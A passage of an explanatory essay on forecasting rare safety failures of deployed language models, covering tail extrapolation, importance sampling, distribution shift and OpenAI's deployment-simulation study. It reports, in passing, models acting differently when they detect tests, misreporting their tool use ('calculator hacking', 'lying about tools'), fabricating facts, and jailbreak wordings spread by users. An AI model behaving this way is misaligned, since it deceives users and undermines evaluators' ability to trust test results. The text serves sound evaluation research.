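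These forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries. The researchers expect the line to extend that far, but nobody can check this before release.

### Which statistic to keep

Both methods are maximum-entropy fits, although Jones and colleagues do not describe them that way, so these results are not a defeat for maximum entropy. The log-normal baseline is the maximum-entropy fit that uses only the mean and variance of all the scores, because the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and variance is always normal.

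The straight line has a similar origin. Choose a high threshold t, and suppose we know what share of scores exceed it and by how much they exceed it on average, a quantity known as the mean excess. Among all distributions of the excess with that mean, the exponential has the greatest entropy. Its density is proportional to exp(−(ψ − t)/m), where m is the mean excess, so log S is a straight line with slope −1/m. (Jones and colleagues find the slope by least squares, which gives a slightly different line from the same family.)

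Suppose we rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceed 2.33, as in a normal distribution. We want to find the score that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

| Mean excess over 2.33 | Forecast from the mean and variance | Forecast from the mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, as in a normal distribution | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

If the scores are normal, keeping the mean excess does little harm, though the forecast is somewhat too high. If the top 1% of scores extends further than it would under a normal distribution, only the mean excess changes much. The mean and variance hardly change because they depend mostly on the other 99% of scores.

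The dispute is then over which statistics to keep, and the principle of maximum entropy cannot resolve it. Treating the overall mean and variance as sufficient statistics means assuming that ordinary prompts carry all the relevant information about the worst ones. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are good evidence against this assumption for their prompts, and extreme value theory gives a general reason to prefer statistics from the tail.

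This also weakens the complaint that readers can't study a tail from data they do not have. A developer willing to release only summary statistics could publish a threshold, the number of prompts above it and their mean excess. Publishing these would reveal no more about the content of the outputs than publishing an overall average does. The three statistics require a continuous measure, such as a per-prompt failure rate, because a five-grade scale like the one in the running example has nothing above its top grade to extrapolate to.

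### Kinds of prompts that the test lacks

A forecast based on a tail statistic can still be wrong. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the Gumbel-tail method to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all of them.

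They also attribute part of the error to noise, which usually pushes forecasts up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a score that one prompt in 1,001 would exceed. Typically fewer prompts would exceed it, about one in 1,780 when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The line therefore makes high scores look too common. This is consistent with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which were more often too high than too low.

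Another part comes from the shape of the tail. If log S bends downwards, as it does for a normal distribution, a straight line overestimates the highest scores. If log S bends upwards, because the tail is heavier than exponential, the line underestimates them.

Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to some unusual kind that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion queries in deployment would include about 100. If the test includes none, its highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through those scores can't reveal the unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can overcome this if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Maximum entropy, confidence limits that assume a particular shape, and extreme-value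 lines all have this limitation.

The eleven underestimates are some evidence, because noise tends to produce overestimates. But they are not independent, since all the models received prompts from the same collection and were scored only on the first word of each response. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts by giving one model a single set of instructions, which probably made the prompts more alike than real users' messages. That could explain why the same method did better on their prompts.

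Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measure how far the line misses, and train the model to reduce the miss. They tried this in a game where a model must keep a password secret, which they designed to make the original forecast fail by including a rare and very effective type of attack that the small test usually lacked. Training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved results on 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't protect against kinds that nobody has thought of. A model may also learn to lower its training score without becoming safer, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend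 checking it with measurements not used in training.

### Making rare failures common

Extrapolation estimates failures that the tester hasn't seen. The alternative is to make failures occur often and then correct the estimate for that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of the two approaches for language models. Wu and Hilton asked how often a model would produce one specified token when the prompts come from an artificial distribution and the software always takes the most probable token, so only the prompts were random. Later researchers have extended the idea to whole answers and to random sampling.

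The correction works as follows. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives output x to a certain prompt, and let s(x) be the probability that a substitute gives the same output. The tester draws k outputs from the substitute and computes

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. If a certain harmful output has a probability of 10⁻⁴ under the real model and 0.5 under the substitute, it will turn up in about half the draws, and each time it will count for only 0.0002. Its contribution comes to 10⁻⁴, as it should. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the substitute can produce every failure that the real model can.

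Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of each model that fail more often than the original. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 draws from the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate failure rates of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

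An estimator that is right on average can still be wrong most of the time. If the substitute rarely produces a type of failure that the real model is prone to, most runs will miss it and estimate too low a rate, while an occasional run will estimate one that is far too high. The best substitute would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model, but building it would require already knowing the rate being estimated. Angell and colleagues instead choose the closest match to it from a family of candidates. They also excluded from the comparison every prompt that had no failures in 10,000 ordinary draws. The agreement is therefore good evidence for rates above about 10⁻⁴, but the much smaller rates they report for some prompts, down to 10⁻¹², remain largely unchecked.

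These estimates made it practical to study how much wording matters. The researchers had another model reword each of 309 harmful prompts 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The average over the 25 rewordings is therefore at least 1.1%, nearly 100,000 times the rate for the original. When the researchers drew ordinary samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, failures appeared at about the predicted rates. Even a very precise failure rate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the rate when people make the same request in their own words.

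Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the highest failure rate among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the task may have been fairly easy because a random split of the rewordings would put versions of the same request in both parts.

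The substitute can also be a distribution over prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied models that almost never fail on school mathematics problems. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating such a rate with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million ordinary samples. The researchers built roughly 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by varying the names and numbers, took a majority vote over several answers to each version, and counted a wrong majority answer as a failure.

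The failures were highly concentrated. In three combinations of model and problem, a single value of one variable accounted for 81 to 86% of failures. For example, most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Taking more votes strengthened the pattern, because voting removes occasional errors and leaves those a model makes every time. The concentrated model at the start of this section is thus an exaggerated but fair picture of some real models, and the design effect for repeated draws on such problems would be large.

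Kim and colleagues use this pattern to sample more efficiently. Their algorithm first samples all versions equally, notes which values occur in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. Weights like those above then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between models that would score about the same on a benchmark. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often (0.061% versus 0.025%).

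Mathematics problems with a few variable parts are a favourable case because a tester can list every value of every variable, which is impossible for requests in ordinary language, and can easily recognise a correct answer. The algorithm also learns where to look only from the failures it finds, so if a round finds none, the next round samples in the same way. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to support a reliable estimate, and the failure rates for those combinations are still unknown.

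*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they are like. According to Angell and colleagues, its method samples from the model's output distribution after tilting it towards high scores from a judge, and its experiments measure how readable a small story-writing model's texts are, not how harmful. When the tilt has the form exp(λ × score), the result is a maximum-entropy distribution with the model's own distribution as the reference. The tester uses this formula to find rare outputs, and can then examine them and weight each one back to its true probability, so the estimate doesn't depend on the tail having an exponential shape.

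## Whether test outputs and deployment outputs form one exchangeable sequence

Averages, bounds and tail estimates all describe outputs to prompts like those in the test. Using them to predict a deployed model's next output also requires assuming that this output belongs to the same exchangeable sequence as the test outputs. That assumption can fail even if the test outputs are exchangeable with one another.

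Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on one kind of prompt, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the traffic after release. The test will probably show no failures, and nearly every deployed output will be a failure. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the deployed failure rate unless something links the two distributions of prompts.

De Finetti's partial exchangeability shows what the link has to be. Treat the test outputs as one group, with long-run failure rate q_T, and the deployed outputs as another, with rate q_D. After k failures in N test outputs, the probability that the next deployed output is a failure is

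If outputs are exchangeable within testing and within deployment, but not across the two, the test failure rate q_T and the deployment failure rate q_D can differ. Given a joint prior density p(q_T, q_D) and k failures in N test outputs, the probability that the next deployment output fails is ∫∫ q_D × L(q_T) × p(q_T, q_D) dq_T dq_D / ∫∫ L(q_T) × p(q_T, q_D) dq_T dq_D, with L(q_T) = q_T^k × (1 − q_T)^(N − k).

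If the mixing distribution p makes the two rates independent, the test results cancel out and leave the prediction unchanged. If p forces the rates to be equal, test and deployment outputs form one exchangeable sequence. More test outputs can't show which is right, because they give information only about q_T.

### Exchangeability by random sampling

A tester can make test and deployment outputs exchangeable by drawing the test prompts at random from deployment prompts. Suppose a company has a list of a million prompts that users sent last month. It picks 100 at random to test a new model, and we then pick one more at random from the rest. Each of the 101 prompts was equally likely to land in any position, so the graded outputs are exchangeable whatever the prompts are like, provided the company uses the same settings, system prompt, tools and grader for all of them.

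Drawing the test prompts at random from last month's traffic makes them exchangeable with the rest of that traffic. But deployment prompts arrive after release, and the similarity of next month's traffic to last month's is still an assumption.

### How tests and traffic come apart

One reason test and deployment outputs may not form one exchangeable sequence is that test prompts are often chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts benchmark, for example, uses real prompts on which earlier models failed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on this benchmark with failure rates in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the benchmark prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In traffic, the rates were 13.7 and 110.2 per 100,000 replies, respectively. The benchmark rate was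 about 1,200 times the traffic rate for violence but only 60 times for sexual content, so violence had the higher failure rate on the benchmark and sexual content had the higher rate in traffic. These differences arise partly because users raise some subjects far more often than others.

The prompts users send also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined 192 shifts in real prompts between periods, user groups and regions, and found that even moderate shifts were associated with large drops in performance, averaging 73%. The researchers trained their own 81 models, so the figure may not hold for large commercial models. But Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's failure rates also varied. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, though system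 prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

Users also adapt to a new model. If someone finds and shares a wording that gets past its refusals, others will use it because it worked, so later prompts depend on earlier outputs. Statisticians call this kind of shift feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes it from the standard case, where the new distribution does not depend on the earlier data. A sample of past traffic cannot include prompts that people will write only after trying the new model.

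A model may respond differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

It is unclear which way this biases the results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more, which suggests that the ordinary test results were too favourable. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model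 that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a false purpose did so in the opposite direction.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get as close as possible to random sampling from deployment. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

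The simulation computes the earlier formula for the failure rate, Σ D(c) × q(c), using the new model's per-prompt failure rates q and the old model's distribution of prompts D. It gives the right answer if the release leaves D unchanged and the simulated replies have the same probabilities as real ones.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, all with ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to conversations like those it included.

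The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results, so the outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

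Replaying real conversations also made tests hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same percentage of real ones.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates, for example, ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

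The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this previous-rate forecast. They scored both by how probable each made the actual counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the results do not support the hypothesis. A few categories with large differences dominate the average, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

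| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories of harmful content that both cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more over the three releases. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

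The simulation also did better against the previous-rate forecast when rates changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reasonably argues that large changes are the most important to get right, but a developer learns which rates have changed a lot only after the release.

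### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. That gives three rates to compare:

- A is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the forecast.
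- B is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations.
- C is the actual rate in production.

The total error is then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B differ only in the conversations, so A/B measures the effect of changed traffic. B and C come from the same model and the same deployment's traffic, so B/C measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real one. The two errors can partly cancel.

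The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used in production, which they have since fixed.

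A random sample of prompts is therefore not enough for exchangeability if the same prompt fails at different rates in the test and in production. The finding is also encouraging, because a developer can fix software more easily than it can predict how users will change. But the releases in the study were similar, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would handle major new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access.

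AI agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. For internal coding work, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the agent's tools. When they gave that model the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

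### The lowest rate the method can detect

According to OpenAI, the simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a model that answers a million queries a day would fail about five times a day.

The limit for discovering new kinds of failure is higher. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for kinds not on their list and found none. They assumed that the search would catch any kind with at least ten examples in the sample and that there were at most ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the search rules out only new kinds that occur in more than 0.00286% of conversations, or about one in 35,000. For rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

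### Measuring the distance from benchmarks to traffic

People outside the company can't sample its traffic, but they can compare benchmark prompts with public conversations. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first similarity measure counts shared words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and the second compares embeddings. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06 on both.

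The comparison shows that these benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. As Kaur points out, it does not measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, which they may resemble much more closely. A reader also cannot convert a difference in wording into a difference in failure rates, since two very different prompts may be equally safe.

Comparing failure rates is a more direct test of whether public prompts can stand in for traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the resulting forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. But errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected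 with agents and tools as for the rest, so old public conversations are a usable substitute for ordinary chat but a poor one for newer uses.

### Reweighting

If the test and the traffic differ only in their mix of prompts, a tester can correct for the difference with weights like those in importance sampling. Let Q(c) be the share of prompt c in the test distribution and P(c) its share in traffic. Each result then gets the weight w(c) = P(c)/Q(c), and

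estimated deployed failure rate = (1/N) × Σ w(cᵢ) × hᵢ,

where hᵢ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) calls data of this kind weighted exchangeable. Their joint probability is a product of one weight function for each item and a factor that doesn't depend on the order. When all the weights are 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

Computing the sum requires knowing which prompts failed, and a published average doesn't include that information. Suppose half the test prompts were attacks and half were ordinary requests, attacks make up 1% of traffic, and the developer reports a failure rate of 1%. Attacks get a weight of 0.02 and ordinary requests 1.98. The deployed rate is 0.02% if all the failures came from attacks, and 1.98%, or 99 times as high, if they all came from ordinary requests.

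Maximum entropy with a uniform reference would make failure independent of the kind of prompt and leave the estimate at 1%. This assumes that attacks are no more likely than ordinary requests to cause a failure. The developer could remove the need for any such assumption by publishing a separate average for each kind of prompt. A reader who knew the share of each kind in deployment traffic could then combine the averages, as long as the test prompts of each kind resembled those in traffic.

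Even complete test results would not always be enough, because the weights depend on P, which usually only the developer can measure. *JAWS* (2022) also requires that the new distribution include nothing the old one excluded. If a kind of prompt is missing from the test, there are no results to reweight.

The per-prompt failure rates must also be the same in the test and in deployment, an assumption that *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) calls conditional exchangeability. The assumption fails if the model behaves differently in tests or if the test environment does not faithfully reproduce deployment. The largest errors in OpenAI's simulation came from an unfaithful test environment, so no reweighting of prompts would have removed them.

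A cruder correction needs only averages, provided that earlier models have both a benchmark result and a known production rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted

log(production rate) = α × log(benchmark failure rate) + β

to three earlier models and used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its Challenging Prompts result. Two coefficients fitted to three points leave little room to detect a bad fit. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate 11.4. Across nine categories, this method scored better than the simulation in three.

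### A reference distribution from the last deployment

Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that knowledge about deployment belongs in the reference distribution. In the running example, an earlier model's grades served as the reference. If those grades came from real traffic, they would contain information about users' prompts that the new test lacks.

OpenAI's results give this reply some support. Maximum entropy gives the previous-rate forecast to a reader who takes the last deployment's rates as the reference and ignores the new test. The simulation did not beat this forecast overall, despite using private conversations and the new model itself. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a related result for models' general performance, which simple persistence (carrying the latest score forward) predicted better than the usual practice of averaging all benchmark scores.

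But this evidence supports the reference distribution, and adding the new average as a constraint can make the forecast much worse. For pass-or-fail results, the new average simply replaces the reference rate. GPT-5.2's production rate for violence was 11.4 per 100,000, close to GPT-5.4's actual 13.7. Starting from that rate and imposing the 16.9% from Challenging Prompts would give an estimate about 1,200 times the actual rate. The constraint helps only if the new average comes from prompts like those in production traffic.

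The reply also doesn't work for new kinds of failure. Maximum entropy only rescales the reference probabilities, so a failure with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever the new test shows. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a reference taken from GPT-5's traffic might have contained no examples of it. But Williams and colleagues found that an audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have revealed it before release.
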